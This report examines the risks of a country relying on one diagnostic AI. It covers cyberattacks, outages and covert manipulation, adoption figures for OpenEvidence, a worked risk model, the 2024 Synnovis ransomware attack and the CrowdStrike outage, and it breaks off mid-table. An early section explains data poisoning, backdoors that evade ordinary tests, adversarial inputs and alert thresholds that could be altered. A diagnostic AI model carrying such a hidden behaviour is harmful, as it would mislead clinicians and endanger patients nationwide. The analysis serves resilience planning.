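# Cyberattacks, outages and hidden manipulation in national AI systems for medical diagnosis

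## The argument against relying on one diagnostic AI

Diagnostic AI is software that reads a patient's images, test results or history and proposes or ranks diagnoses. The earliest programs, from the 1970s, were called "expert systems". Their makers wrote medical knowledge by hand as rules such as "if the patient has this sign, consider that disease". According to a short history from Future Leaders, Stanford's MYCIN ranked the bacteria likely to be causing an infection and was right 65% of the time, while INTERNIST, from Pittsburgh, held rules for 80% of all diagnoses in internal medicine. Current systems learn from examples instead. Image models learn from scans that doctors have already labelled, and language models learn from text, which lets them answer typed questions about a patient.

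One wrong answer from a diagnostic AI puts one patient at risk, but when most of a country's doctors use the same program, a single outage or hidden change can affect patients across the country at once. This risk grows with concentration, the share of a country's diagnoses that depend on one system, supplier or underlying model. Greater concentration also gives a hostile government more to gain from causing an outage or making a hidden change. Part of this argument is inference, because no publicly known attack has covertly changed a national diagnostic AI. The case against relying on one rests on related incidents, laboratory experiments and reasoning about how medicine chooses its tools.

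### The path of one request

When a doctor in a district hospital suspects pneumonia and orders a chest X-ray, the scanner produces an image file, and the hospital's record system attaches the patient's age, symptoms and earlier results. Anyone who can write to that system can change this material before the AI receives it. An attacker might simply swap two patients' files, or might use an adversarial input, which is an image or text altered to make an AI system misread it, often in ways a person would not notice.

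The hospital then sends the file over a network to a data centre. The request fails at this point if a cable is cut or a criminal gang has locked the hospital's computers. Encryption makes it hard to alter the file on the way, but an attacker who controls a machine at either end does not need to break the encryption. The data centre often belongs to a cloud company that rents computers to the AI supplier and thousands of other customers. If the cloud company has an outage, the diagnostic AI goes down too, even if its own code has no faults.

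The model, stored in the data centre, is a very large file of numbers that turns the X-ray into a score, such as a 0.87 probability of pneumonia. Anyone who changes those numbers changes the answers for every hospital that uses the model. An attacker can also change them indirectly through data poisoning, which means placing false or crafted material in the data the model learns from. This can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so the model still passes every ordinary test.

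The supplier replaces the model or the software around it from time to time. A single update can reach every customer within hours, which lets the supplier repair faults quickly but can also spread new ones, whether introduced through carelessness or malice.

The last stage is the answer on the doctor's screen. Software controls what appears there, for instance by showing an alert for any score above 0.5. Someone who raises that threshold to 0.9 can remove the pneumonia alert without touching the image, the network or the model. The doctor may catch the omission by looking at the X-ray. But people who work with a usually reliable machine are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

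Security engineers distinguish two kinds of failure along this path. An outage is a loss of availability, which means the system does not work when it is needed. A loss of integrity means that data, software or outputs have been changed without authority. Users notice an outage because the screen is blank, but they may not notice a loss of integrity. Covert manipulation is a loss of integrity in which someone deliberately changes a system's outputs and intends the change to go unnoticed while the system appears to work.

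A hospital that discovers its AI's answers are corrupt will switch the AI off, which causes an outage. Hospitals need a fallback for when the main system is unavailable or no longer trusted, whether that is a second system, a local model or unaided doctors. Unaided doctors are a weaker fallback if they have lost skill through lack of practice since the AI took over the task (deskilling).

### Why medicine might settle on one system

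These risks would matter less if hospitals used many different systems. But the philosophers Sparrow and Hatherley (2019) expected medicine to converge on a single AI for each task, and they gave three reasons in *The Promise and Perils of AI in Medicine*.

The first is doctors' duty to give their patients the best care they can. If one system reads mammograms more accurately than its rivals, a doctor who keeps using a rival is knowingly accepting missed cancers that the better system would have caught. The doctor would struggle to justify that to a patient whose cancer was missed.

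Fear of seeming inferior gives institutions their own motive to choose the system everyone else uses. A hospital with the second-best system has to explain its choice to patients, insurers and the staff it hopes to recruit, while a hospital that uses the common system does not, even when that system fails.

Data then make the leading system harder to displace. These systems improve by learning from cases, and the system with the most users gets the most cases. A small early lead in accuracy therefore attracts customers, whose data widen the lead. A newcomer, even one with a better design, starts without those data.

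If all this holds, each diagnostic task ends up with a single point of failure, a component whose failure stops everything that depends on it. Sparrow and Hatherley concluded that a malfunction would harm far more patients than any bad doctor could. The comparison is sound, though limited. An incompetent doctor harms only their own patients, and colleagues may notice. A faulty model makes the same mistake in every hospital on the same day, and colleagues may not notice because they are using it too.

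The duty to use the best system is the premise most open to challenge, because "best" can mean two things. The best system for one doctor with one patient is the most accurate one, but the best arrangement for a country might be several slightly worse systems that don't all fail together. No doctor can create that arrangement alone, because switching to the second-best system makes that doctor's diagnoses less accurate and barely changes the national risk. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on British finance, describes the same problem among banks that all buy from the same few AI suppliers, and says that concentration turns "individually reasonable decisions into a collective vulnerability". It adds that no single firm can fully observe how much the whole sector depends on one supplier. So Sparrow and Hatherley's convergence is a prediction about what happens when each doctor and hospital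 chooses separately. A health ministry or an insurer could prevent it by paying for more than one system.

The argument also concerns one system *per task*. This was somewhat reassuring in 2019, because losing the mammogram reader would leave the software for skin lesions running. It is less reassuring with general-purpose models, because one model can answer questions about skin, lungs and drug doses.

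### How far the convergence has gone by 2026

The best test case is OpenEvidence, an American company whose chatbot answers doctors' questions from medical journals. It is free to clinicians and earns its money mainly from advertising. Most reports say it reaches about two-thirds of US doctors. Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* cites NBC News's figure that 65% of them used it in April 2026, across almost 27 million clinical encounters. Seven months earlier, Bloomberg had reported that half of American doctors had signed up. Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) attributes the matching count of 650,000 physicians to the company. Signing up requires a federal provider number, so the users are at least real clinicians.

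In October 2026 the medical journal JAMA published the first large study of how clinicians use OpenEvidence. According to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), the researchers, three of whom work for OpenEvidence, examined about 271 million questions that 952,008 verified US clinicians asked between January 2024 and June 2026. Of these clinicians, 556,200 were physicians, and many of the rest were nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265. *OpenEvidence* (2026), on the medical site iamedicale.org, reports that 90% of users return the next month.

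These numbers don't quite fit together. If 650,000 physicians are 65% of the profession, then the 556,200 in the JAMA study are about 56% of it, and that count covers thirty months where the higher one is supposed to describe a single April. Perhaps the researchers left out accounts they could not verify. Other measures scatter further:

| Measure | Result | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
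| US doctors using OpenEvidence, April 2026 | about 65% | NBC News, via Gizmodo |
| Physicians in the JAMA study, January 2024 to June 2026 | 556,200 | the platform's own records |
| US physicians using OpenEvidence, July 2026 | about 40% | company estimate |
| Hospital doctors using it at one hospital | 51.9% | staff survey |
| Its share of the AI use that physicians reported, 2025 | 44.9% | physician survey |

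The 40% estimate comes from *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), a news article in the Journal of Medical Internet Research. The last two rows come from *OpenEvidence* (Paragi, 2026), an assessment for hospitals in Louisiana, which also cites the company's report that more than 40% of physicians use it *daily*. EMARKETER's market-research report, *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes*, does not rank OpenEvidence first. But in a July press release, OpenEvidence (2026) claimed that physicians choose it "over every other AI chatbot combined", and credited the finding to an independent study from Stanford and Harvard.

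Between two-fifths and two-thirds of American doctors appear to use one product, OpenEvidence. That is a remarkable share for a company founded in 2022, but the argument against relying on one diagnostic AI depends more on how many diagnoses go through a single system. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that diagnosis made up 13.9% of the questions in the JAMA study. That comes to roughly 38 million questions in two and a half years. Treatment and management made up a third. In most of these exchanges, the doctor looks something up and then decides, much as with a textbook. If OpenEvidence became unavailable, American doctors would work more slowly and with more frustration, but they would still be able to diagnose patients.

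In the same study, however, clinicians often asked about fields other than their own. Such questions ranged from 35% of the total in the specialty with the lowest share to 88% in emergency medicine. A cardiologist can usually spot a bad answer about the heart but is much less able to spot one about a rash, so corrupted answers would tend to be on subjects where the clinician is least able to catch the error.

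The software is also becoming part of hospitals' record systems. On 3 December 2026 OpenEvidence offered every US hospital and health system free integration with their electronic records, according to *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026). Once a hospital integrates the tool, every patient's data passes through it, so replacing it is harder than typing a question into a different website.

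### Whether there is a best system to converge on

Sparrow and Hatherley's duty needs a winner, and in 2026 researchers could not agree on one. In June the journal Nature Medicine published a comparison by Eric Oermann and colleagues, from NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin. They set two specialised clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, against three general-purpose models. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores:

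| System | Licensing-exam questions (500), % correct | HealthBench items (500), score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

HealthBench measures how well an answer agrees with expert clinicians. In a separate test, twelve clinicians ranked answers to 100 real questions from physicians without knowing which system wrote them. The general models again ranked highest, and the clinical tools did about as well as the AI summary at the top of a Google search.

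Spichak reports that the journal's peer reviewers objected to the first two tests because the benchmark questions and answers may have been in the general models' training data. The team responded with the 100 real questions, which two outside experts, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, considered the most compelling part of the study. Ghassemi also said that a holistic ranking favours models that write fluently. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had earlier asked for access to its software to build a competing product. Oermann stands by the results and says that the team disclosed its interests as the rules required.

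A second comparison had the opposite result. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 practising physicians judge pairs of anonymous answers to 620 real questions from doctors, each in the judge's own specialty. OpenEvidence ranked first on all five qualities they rated. On accuracy, its wins exceeded its losses by 24.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, while GPT-5.5's losses exceeded its wins by 21.1 points. OpenEvidence's advantage was smaller on questions from HealthBench (14.1 points on accuracy) and among judges who weren't already OpenEvidence users. The company supplied the questions from its own platform, sent out the surveys and, as Spichak notes, paid the physicians, although none of the researchers works for it.

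The conflict is probably less deep than it looks. Feng and colleagues drew their main questions from the service that OpenEvidence's engineers had tuned, and they say its lead is unsurprising. Even on those questions, judges rated OpenEvidence more accurate in only 38.1% of its pairings with Claude; the rest were ties or losses. Results also vary with the difficulty of the test. Boing Boing cites an unpublished study in which OpenEvidence answered fewer than 45% of the harder questions correctly, after a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam. A doctor trying to fulfil the duty to use the best system could not tell from this evidence which system that is, and the suppliers would have changed their models by the time anyone settled the question. Two of the three general models had new version numbers by the second study.

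The premise about data is also weak in its simple form. OpenEvidence holds a log of 271 million clinical questions, more than any newcomer could collect quickly, yet general models without that log beat it in one careful comparison. Ghassemi's explanation is that general models, once large enough, often outperform smaller bespoke ones. The premise that institutions feel pressure to keep up with each other does hold up. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA* reports that 81% of the nearly 1,700 physicians surveyed by the American Medical Association in early 2026 used AI in their work, more than double the share in 2023. Anupam Jena of Harvard, a lead researcher on the JAMA study, contrasts this with electronic health records, which spread slowly until government regulation sped up their adoption.

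Several systems still compete for American doctors' questions. UpToDate and Doximity have their own clinical tools, OpenAI and Anthropic sell versions of their models for health care, and many hospitals are introducing assistants that run on general-purpose models. Individual doctors use more than one. Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a research and education centre, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes tricky cases to a general model. OpenEvidence, the leading system, has withdrawn from both the EU and the UK, according to Stenlund (2026) in *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*.

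Competing products can still depend on the same underlying model. If five hospital assistants all run on one company's model, a fault in that model affects all five. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that reliance on a few shared models can create single points of failure across whole sectors, including health care. It is hard for outsiders to establish how many products share a model. Oermann and colleagues point out that the architectures and base models of the clinical tools they tested aren't public. A ministry that counted brands would therefore get only an upper limit on the number of independent systems in its country, and the true number could be much smaller.

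### A worked example

It takes some arithmetic to tell whether one system is more dangerous than many. Suppose a country makes 1,000,000 diagnostic readings a year, and every system, large or small, has a 1% chance each year of developing a fault that spoils 5% of that system's readings for the year.

A fault in a single national system spoils 50,000 readings and happens one year in a hundred, so the average loss is 0.01 × 50,000 = 500 readings a year. If the work is divided equally among 100 independent systems, each handles 10,000 readings, and a fault in one spoils 500. Each system has a 1% chance of a fault per year, so the country can expect one fault a year, and the average loss is again 500 readings.

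| | One system | 100 independent systems |
|---|---|---|
| Average bad readings a year | 500 | 500 |
| Chance of at least one fault in a year | 1% | 63% |
| Bad readings from one fault | 50,000 | 500 |
| Chance of 5,000 or more bad readings in a year | 1% | about 1 in 13 million |

Both arrangements produce the same number of wrong readings on average. The single system has no fault in 99 years out of 100, while the divided country has a fault somewhere in nearly two years out of three. But a bad year is much worse with the single system. A health service can handle 500 wrong readings with repeat scans and second opinions. After a national fault, it has 50,000 wrong readings scattered among a million and no list of which they are, so it may have to check the whole million again without the system that normally does the checking.

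The right-hand column of the table depends on the 100 systems being independent. If they all run on the same underlying model and the fault is in that model, the results in the left-hand column apply instead.

Equal averages also depend on the faults being accidents, because attackers choose their targets. A state actor, meaning a government agency or a group working for one, has limited staff and time and will use them where a successful attack brings the most. Suppose that breaking into any of these systems takes a skilled team a year. Few governments would put that year into spoiling 500 readings in one region, but spoiling 50,000, or gaining the power to halt diagnosis nationwide during a crisis, might well seem worth the effort.

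Suppose the yearly chance of a successful attack on a system is proportional to its share of the country's readings, with a 1% chance for a system that handles them all. As before, an attack spoils 5% of a system's readings. The single system still averages 500 bad readings a year. Each of the 100 small systems has a 0.01% chance of an attack that spoils 500 readings, so together they average 100 × 0.0001 × 500 = 5 bad readings a year. Under this assumption, dividing the work cuts the expected damage a hundredfold.

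In general, the expected damage equals 500 × Σs², where s is each system's share of readings. Economists use the same sum of squared shares to measure how concentrated a market is. A dominant supplier can account for most of the damage even when it has rivals. If one system has 65% of readings and seven others have 5% each, the sum is 0.44 and the expected damage is 220 bad readings a year, about 211 of them from the largest system.

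Strict proportionality is only a convenient guess. Attackers who find a flaw in a component that all the small systems share can hit them together with little more effort than hitting one. Criminals after a quick ransom may prefer small, badly run targets. A spy who wants to harm a particular patient will attack the hospital that treats that patient, whatever its size. The example needs only the weaker assumption that a state seeking national effect will put more effort into attacking a bigger target.

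### The case for one well-defended system

People who run large systems reply, with good reason, that one national system can be better protected than many small ones, because much of the cost of security is fixed. A team that watches for intruders day and night costs about the same whether it guards 10,000 readings or 1,000,000, and so does an expert who inspects each update before release. A national system can afford both. If the work were divided among a hundred small suppliers, most would have to make do with a part-time administrator and a backlog of unpatched software.

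The same figures show how much more secure the national system has to be. Expected damage is the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the number of readings that a success spoils. If the national system attracts 100 times as many serious attempts as any one small system, the country faces the same number of attempts under either arrangement, but each success against the national system does 100 times the damage. For expected damage to be equal, an attempt on the national system must have one-hundredth the chance of succeeding. If one attempt in ten succeeds against the small systems, no more than one in a thousand can succeed against the national system. The gap between a first-rate security operation and a neglected hospital server could be that wide, and if it is wider, the national system has the lower expected damage.

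Central defence doesn't improve the worst case, since a successful attack still spoils 50,000 readings. Good defences against intruders also do little to stop a supplier from releasing a faulty update or ending the service. A country that accepts the argument for central defence therefore still has reason to want a fallback.

Evidence could settle much of the dispute. The most useful would be counts of serious attempts and successful attacks on large and small medical suppliers over the same years, with the method of entry recorded. Public breach figures are a poor substitute because a well-staffed company can look worse simply by finding intrusions that a neglected one would miss. A fairer test would give one team of hired testers the same budget and time against a national system as against a random sample of small ones. It would record how often they got in, whether they could change a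 diagnosis, and how long it took anyone to notice. The small systems' suppliers would also have to disclose which models, cloud companies and software libraries they use. If most relied on the same two or three, the country would have many poorly defended systems with very little independence between them.

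## The 2024 ransomware attack on London's blood tests

In June 2024, south-east London lost a diagnostic service that most of its doctors shared. The service was a group of blood laboratories, not an AI, and was run by a company called Synnovis. A criminal gang locked the company's computers on 3 June, and blood testing in the area fell to about a tenth of its normal volume. Hospitals postponed well over a thousand operations and other procedures, and a long wait for a test result contributed to one patient's death.

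### Why the region shared one service

In 2018 the NHS in south-east London invited bids to run and modernise the region's pathology, the testing of blood, urine and tissue. It had sound reasons to pool its laboratories. Synnovis' *Modernising pathology services in south east London* describes outdated laboratories and IT, regular interruptions from unplanned downtime, and inconsistency between laboratories. The contract went to SYNLAB, a European testing company, in partnership with two NHS trusts (public bodies that each run a group of hospitals), Guy's and St Thomas' and King's College Hospital. Synnovis' *SYNLAB UK & Ireland partners with the NHS to deliver pathology services* (2021) gives a start date of 1 April 2021 and a term of 15 years. According to the notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, the contract covers about 37.2 million tests and more than 1,300 staff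 on five sites, and includes plans for a central hub to take over work from the separate laboratories.

The neighbouring Lewisham and Greenwich trust opted out. According to the campaign site NHS For Sale, the contract's size and the preference for a private partner deterred the trust, and it joined a publicly run network with two other trusts instead.

The old laboratories' regular stoppages resemble the frequent small faults of the divided country in the worked example. Pooling promised fewer stoppages but did not guarantee first-rate security. Bloomberg News found that a group of the affected hospitals had known for years about digital flaws that left them open to attack (Claims Journal, 2025), although this doesn't establish how the gang got into Synnovis.

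### What stopped working

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the attackers then offer to sell the key. Qilin, the Russian gang behind the attack, said it had demanded $50 million. It also told the BBC that the attack was revenge for British actions in a war it did not name, according to BBC News' *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025). Qilin had an obvious reason to claim a better motive than money, and the NHS treats the attack as a crime rather than the work of a state.

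The attack reached almost all of Synnovis's IT systems. In a statement carried by Pathology in Practice's *Cyberattack update from Synnovis*, the company said the damage ran from the analysers' ability to identify and process samples to the sending of results. The analysers, which measure what is in the blood, remained in place, but the software that linked each sample to a patient, a list of tests and a waiting doctor was unavailable.

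The gang also stole files from an administrative drive and published them on 20 June. NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025) says there is no evidence that the gang published the separate database holding most test requests and results. The attack therefore harmed patients' treatment by reducing the availability of blood tests.

Laboratory staff went back to working by hand. Anneliese Rigby, an anaesthetist at King's, said in BBC News' *Hospitals grapple with aftermath of cyber attack* (2024) that a blood test that used to take an hour could now take six hours. Staff checked every result twice, and two people typed it into the system line by line. Guy's and St Thomas' asked medical students to volunteer for 10- or 12-hour shifts carrying blood tests around the hospital, according to BBC News' *Trainees urged to help hospitals after cyber-attack*.

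NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024), a weekly bulletin, tracked the recovery. The testing figures below cover the whole of south-east London, and the other figures cover only the two worst-hit trusts. The table uses the corrected number wherever a later bulletin gave one.

| Week in 2024 | Blood testing, share of normal | Procedures postponed | Outpatient appointments postponed | Organs diverted to other trusts |
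|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–9 June | about 10% | 814 | 900 | 18 |
| 10–16 June | about 30% | 383 | 1,301 | 46 |
| 17–23 June | about 45% | 205 | 1,300 | 15 |
| 15–21 July | 60% | 46 | 1,122 | 20 |
| 16–22 September | no figure; services "near-normal" | 5 | 6 | 0 |

If those percentages held throughout each week, the region missed 90%, 70% and 55% of its normal testing in the first three weeks, or a little over two full weeks of work. In the worked example's imaginary country, which has a million readings a year, the same shortfall would be about 41,000 readings. That is not far below the 50,000 that one hidden fault would spoil, but a hospital with an outage knows which tests it has not done.

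Synnovis rebuilt its systems in order of clinical need. Family doctors had the full range of tests back by late September, and the blood transfusion systems followed in the autumn. On 18 December, Synnovis said in its *Update on Cyber Incident* (2024) that "almost all" services were available again, while NHS England says that all services had returned by December. But according to The Record's *Ransomware attack continues to disrupt healthcare in London nearly two years later* (2026), South London and Maudsley, a mental health trust, was still ordering tests and receiving results on paper in early 2026. The trust estimated that 161,560 reports had reached patients' records late.

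### Who could wait and who could not

The hospitals still had their doctors, wards and operating theatres, but they lacked blood tests. How much that mattered depended on what a doctor needed the tests for.

The attack disrupted blood transfusion most severely. Before giving blood, a laboratory normally tests the donor's blood against the patient's, a step called cross-matching, because a mismatch can kill. The affected trusts could not do this, so they gave type O blood, which is safe for all patients, as Pathology in Practice's *Synnovis cyberattack* explains. The extra demand for type O contributed to a national shortage. By 25 July the affected hospitals had needed an extra 1.7 days' worth of O negative blood, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK hospitals face unprecedented blood shortage after cyber attack* (2024). National stocks that day stood at 1.6 days. NHS Blood and Transplant's *NHS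 calls national blood shortage amber alert* (2024) also attributes the shortage to unfilled donor appointments, and includes a request for hospitals across the country to save type O for essential cases.

Surgeons can't safely start some operations without matched blood in reserve. King's kept three of its 17 theatres shut and sent 25 heart patients to St George's in south-west London, which had working laboratories. One of them, a 76-year-old man, had just had a heart attack and urgently needed a quadruple bypass. Other trusts took donated organs, mostly kidneys, because the transplants could not be delayed.

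Emergency departments stayed open but suspended optional tests for HIV and hepatitis. Family doctors kept seeing patients but could order blood tests only for urgent cases. In the first week, NHS managers reserved half of the remaining testing capacity for patients at the two big hospital trusts. According to NHS England's running count, those trusts had postponed 1,255 procedures by the end of the third week, almost three-quarters of the eventual total, but only a third of the outpatient appointments they would eventually postpone. As testing recovered, operations seem to have taken priority, while the trusts were still postponing more than a thousand outpatient appointments a week into late July.

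Delays may harm even patients who can wait for treatment. Cancer patients partway through radiotherapy are at particular risk in hospital cyberattacks, because tumour cells can regrow during a gap in treatment, according to the review *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*. Some doctors had to treat patients without the tests they wanted. When staff at Guy's and St Thomas' raised this, managers promised to support decisions based on their "best professional judgment". Such judgment is much less useful for estimating the level of potassium in someone's blood than for making a diagnosis that a doctor can reach by examining the patient.

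Pathology networks in north central and south west London took on some of the work by testing samples from family doctors, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Nearly 200 patients harmed in major cyber attack* (2025). The arrangement began with two boroughs and covered all six by the third week. NHS England said that by late July every practice could get urgent results within five working days. SYNLAB also brought in staff from its other British laboratories and from 12 countries. All this help came from organisations whose computers the gang had not locked. If all of London had relied on Synnovis, the samples would have had to travel much further.

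### Counting the patients harmed

Three published counts of harmed patients differ:

| Published | Incidents | Severe harm | Moderate harm | Low harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, from the regional NHS board | 498 | 0 | 5 | 114 |
| January 2025, from Bloomberg News | not given | 2 | 11 | more than 120 |
| June 2025, from the Health Service Journal | nearly 600 | 1 | 14 | 155 |

The NHS classes harm as severe if it is permanent or may shorten the patient's life, among other criteria. Moderate harm needs follow-up care, and low harm needs only extra observation or minor treatment. The number of reported cases grew partly because reviews continued after the first count. Digital Health News' *Synnovis attack led to at least five cases of ‘moderate’ patient harm* (2024), which published that count, noted that 91 incidents were still under review. The counts also differed in coverage,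 since Bloomberg combined figures from the regional board with others from the two hospital trusts. The drop from two severe cases to one has no public explanation. Reviewers may have regraded a case, or one patient may have appeared in two sets of figures.

Figures for individual trusts are also hard to compare. Guy's and St Thomas' had 56 cases of harm in the November 2024 count, but it later told The Record, in response to a freedom of information request, that it had no recorded harm. Lewisham and Greenwich reported more than 11,000 cancelled appointments, which is odd for a trust that had opted out of the contract. The figure is close to the regional total, so the trust may have been repeating that.

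That regional total is 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 procedures, which NHS England later rounded to "over 11,000". It covers two trusts and leaves out blood tests that family doctors put off. It is also based on what NHS England called "unvalidated management information", and some of the corrections were large. NHS England first reported that 111 cancer treatments had been postponed in the second week, then corrected this to 29 in its next bulletin. The corrected weekly figures for procedures add up to 1,402 over the first three weeks, 147 more than the running total published at the time. The totals are accurate enough to show the scale of the disruption, but not for finer comparisons.

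### The death at King's

In June 2025 King's confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. The trust had carried out a detailed review, as is standard after such a death, and investigators found several contributing factors. One was a long wait for a blood test result, which they attributed to the attack. The trust kept the other factors confidential.

According to The Record, King's found the case through a field it had added to its incident reports after the attack, and could not determine whether the attack had directly affected the outcome. The investigators established that the delay was part of what went wrong, but not that a prompt result would have saved the patient. Nick Woodier of the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates safety failures in English health care, told The Record that safety scientists look for contributing factors because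 so many people and machines together produce an outcome.

The figure of one death could therefore be too high or too low. This patient might have died anyway, and other deaths may not have been linked to the attack because nobody filled in the field or because the harm came months later. The health department's national data for 2024 record no excess deaths from any cyber incident in the NHS.

### A whole hospital network in New Mexico

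An attack on the University of New Mexico Health System on 26 October 2026 affected far more equipment than the London attack and ended far sooner. Employees received phone alerts to switch off and unplug every desktop computer, so part of the outage was deliberate, to limit the attack. For about two hours, ambulances went to other hospitals in Albuquerque and Santa Fe (Greig, 2026, *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack*). The system suspended outpatient surgery and cancelled appointments at more than 30 clinics (Associated Press, 2026, *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients*). Two days later, all its facilities were working and it had paid no ransom (Greig, 2026, *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers*). By then the gang, which called itself BYOD, had apologised and offered the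 decryption keys for free.

The London attack disrupted one input, blood tests, for months, while the New Mexico hospital lost most of its computers for about a day. The shorter outage seems to have done much less harm, but it could have been worse. The hospital is the state's only Level 1 trauma centre, the highest grade of emergency care, so no other hospital in the state could offer equal care for the worst injuries. In March 2026, a ransomware attack on the University of Mississippi Medical Center, also its state's only Level 1 trauma centre, caused weeks of disruption.

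### How far a laboratory resembles an AI

A blood sample has to travel by road to a laboratory with spare machines and staff, whereas an X-ray image can reach another data centre in seconds. Engineers can also start a second copy of a diagnostic model wherever they have suitable computers. Judged on this difference alone, a country should recover from the loss of a diagnostic AI much faster than London recovered from the loss of Synnovis.

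Yet Synnovis lost software, and replacing it still took months. Its engineers had to rebuild the infrastructure, test the new systems and bring them into use site by site. The link between the laboratories and one trust's patient records was still missing a year and a half later. A diagnostic AI built into hospital records would have similar links to every hospital in the country. Copying the model would not restore those links, nor would it help if the fault were in the model itself.

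The other difference is that a doctor can read an X-ray without the AI, but nobody can read a potassium level by looking at a patient. Losing an AI that reads X-rays should therefore do less harm than losing a laboratory, if enough doctors can still read X-rays well. Synnovis's staff knew how to process samples by hand, yet the region managed only a tenth of its normal testing in the first week. Doctors who had stopped reading scans because the AI did it would be out of practice as well as short of time.

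## The 2024 CrowdStrike update and later cloud outages

Six weeks after the attack on Synnovis, hospitals suffered a much larger failure that no attacker had caused. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed an estimated 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Solomon (2026) in *What Health Care Organizations Have Learned From Telecommunication Outages*. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and banks, hospitals and emergency call centres lost the use of computers on the same day.

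### How one file crashed millions of computers

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, monitors a computer for signs of intrusion. It runs deep inside the operating system, so a fault in it can crash the whole computer rather than just one program. Attackers keep changing their methods, so CrowdStrike updates Falcon often, and the updates install automatically.

Dennis, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, describe that night at ECU Health, the group of nine hospitals in North Carolina where they work. CrowdStrike released the file at 12:09 am local time, with a logic error that crashed Windows computers running recent versions of Falcon. It issued a corrected file 78 minutes later, at 1:27 am, but this came too late for the machines that had already downloaded the faulty one. ECU's first reports of crashed screens came at 1:30 am, three minutes after the correction.

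ECU counted 8,647 crashes, equivalent to about 60% of its devices. Most machines recovered when staff restarted them, because restarting let them download the corrected file. Another 729 did not, so technicians had to go to each one, typically to start it in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file by hand. ECU closed its last command centre about 30 hours after the first reports.

The group's patient record system kept running, but staff at crashed workstations could not open it, and some could not see X-rays or laboratory results. They would also have been unable to reach a diagnostic AI in a distant data centre, even if it was working. ECU was lucky that the crash happened at night, when few people were using the records, so many of the servers that deliver them were idle and escaped it. Nurses could still give medicines with the help of mobile phones that ECU had handed out a few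 months earlier.

Dennis and colleagues say ECU operated much as usual, though they work in the department that ran the response. Elsewhere, the American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) reported delayed and cancelled procedures and diverted patients, with some of the disruption caused by outages at local emergency call centres.

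### What a staged release would have changed

CrowdStrike sent the file to millions of computers at once. In a staged release, a supplier sends an update to a small share of customers, checks for problems, and extends it to the rest only if none appear. The crashes were immediate and obvious, so if CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines and waited a few hours, it would very likely have stopped there, with about 85,000 crashed computers instead of 8.5 million.

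Customers can also pause updates themselves. Carl Virtanen, chief technology officer of the digital department at University Health Network in Toronto, told Solomon that pausing software updates had limited the number of devices that crashed there. The faulty file was available for only 78 minutes in the middle of the night, so the pause must have been in place very early to help. The network postponed several non-urgent appointments and restored all its critical clinical systems by the end of the day.

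Delaying a security update leaves the customers who receive it last exposed to whatever new attack it was meant to stop. Updates to a diagnostic model are less urgent, because if last month's version read X-rays well, it will still read them well next week.

However, a staged release only catches faults that somebody notices. If a new version of a diagnostic AI missed slightly more small tumours than the old one, it could pass every stage unless someone compared its answers with confirmed diagnoses, which can take months for cancer.

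### What internet scans of American hospitals found

The best national figures come from researchers at the University of California, San Diego, who had already built a system that detects ransomware attacks on hospitals by checking whether their computers still respond over the internet. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses the system's records for the day of the outage and about two weeks on either side.

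Every three hours, the system contacted each hospital's internet addresses and counted the responses. The researchers treated a hospital as down when its count differed from the previous two weeks' average by at least two standard deviations, which is well outside the usual variation. Every two and a half hours, the system also contacted the points where hospitals' record systems exchange data with outside software. There, the researchers measured downtime from the first failure to respond until the next response.

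Of the 2,232 hospitals with usable data, 759 (34.0%) showed a disruption right after the update. The address check alone detected 460 of them, the record-system check alone detected 206, and both detected 93. The record-system result is more convincing because the researchers published a baseline for it. There were 128 failures on 19 July, compared with an average of 6 a day before and 10.5 a day after. They gave no baseline for the address check, so ordinary fluctuations may explain some of the 460.

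The team then worked out what 1,098 of the disrupted services were for by visiting their web addresses and reading the code behind the pages.

| Kind of service | Number | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-facing | 239 | 21.8% | viewing scans, reading patient records, fetal monitoring |
| Operational | 169 | 15.4% | staff schedules, printers, insurance payments |
| Research | 58 | 5.3% | clinical trial databases |
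| Not relevant or unidentified | 631 | 57.5% | test sites, donation pages |

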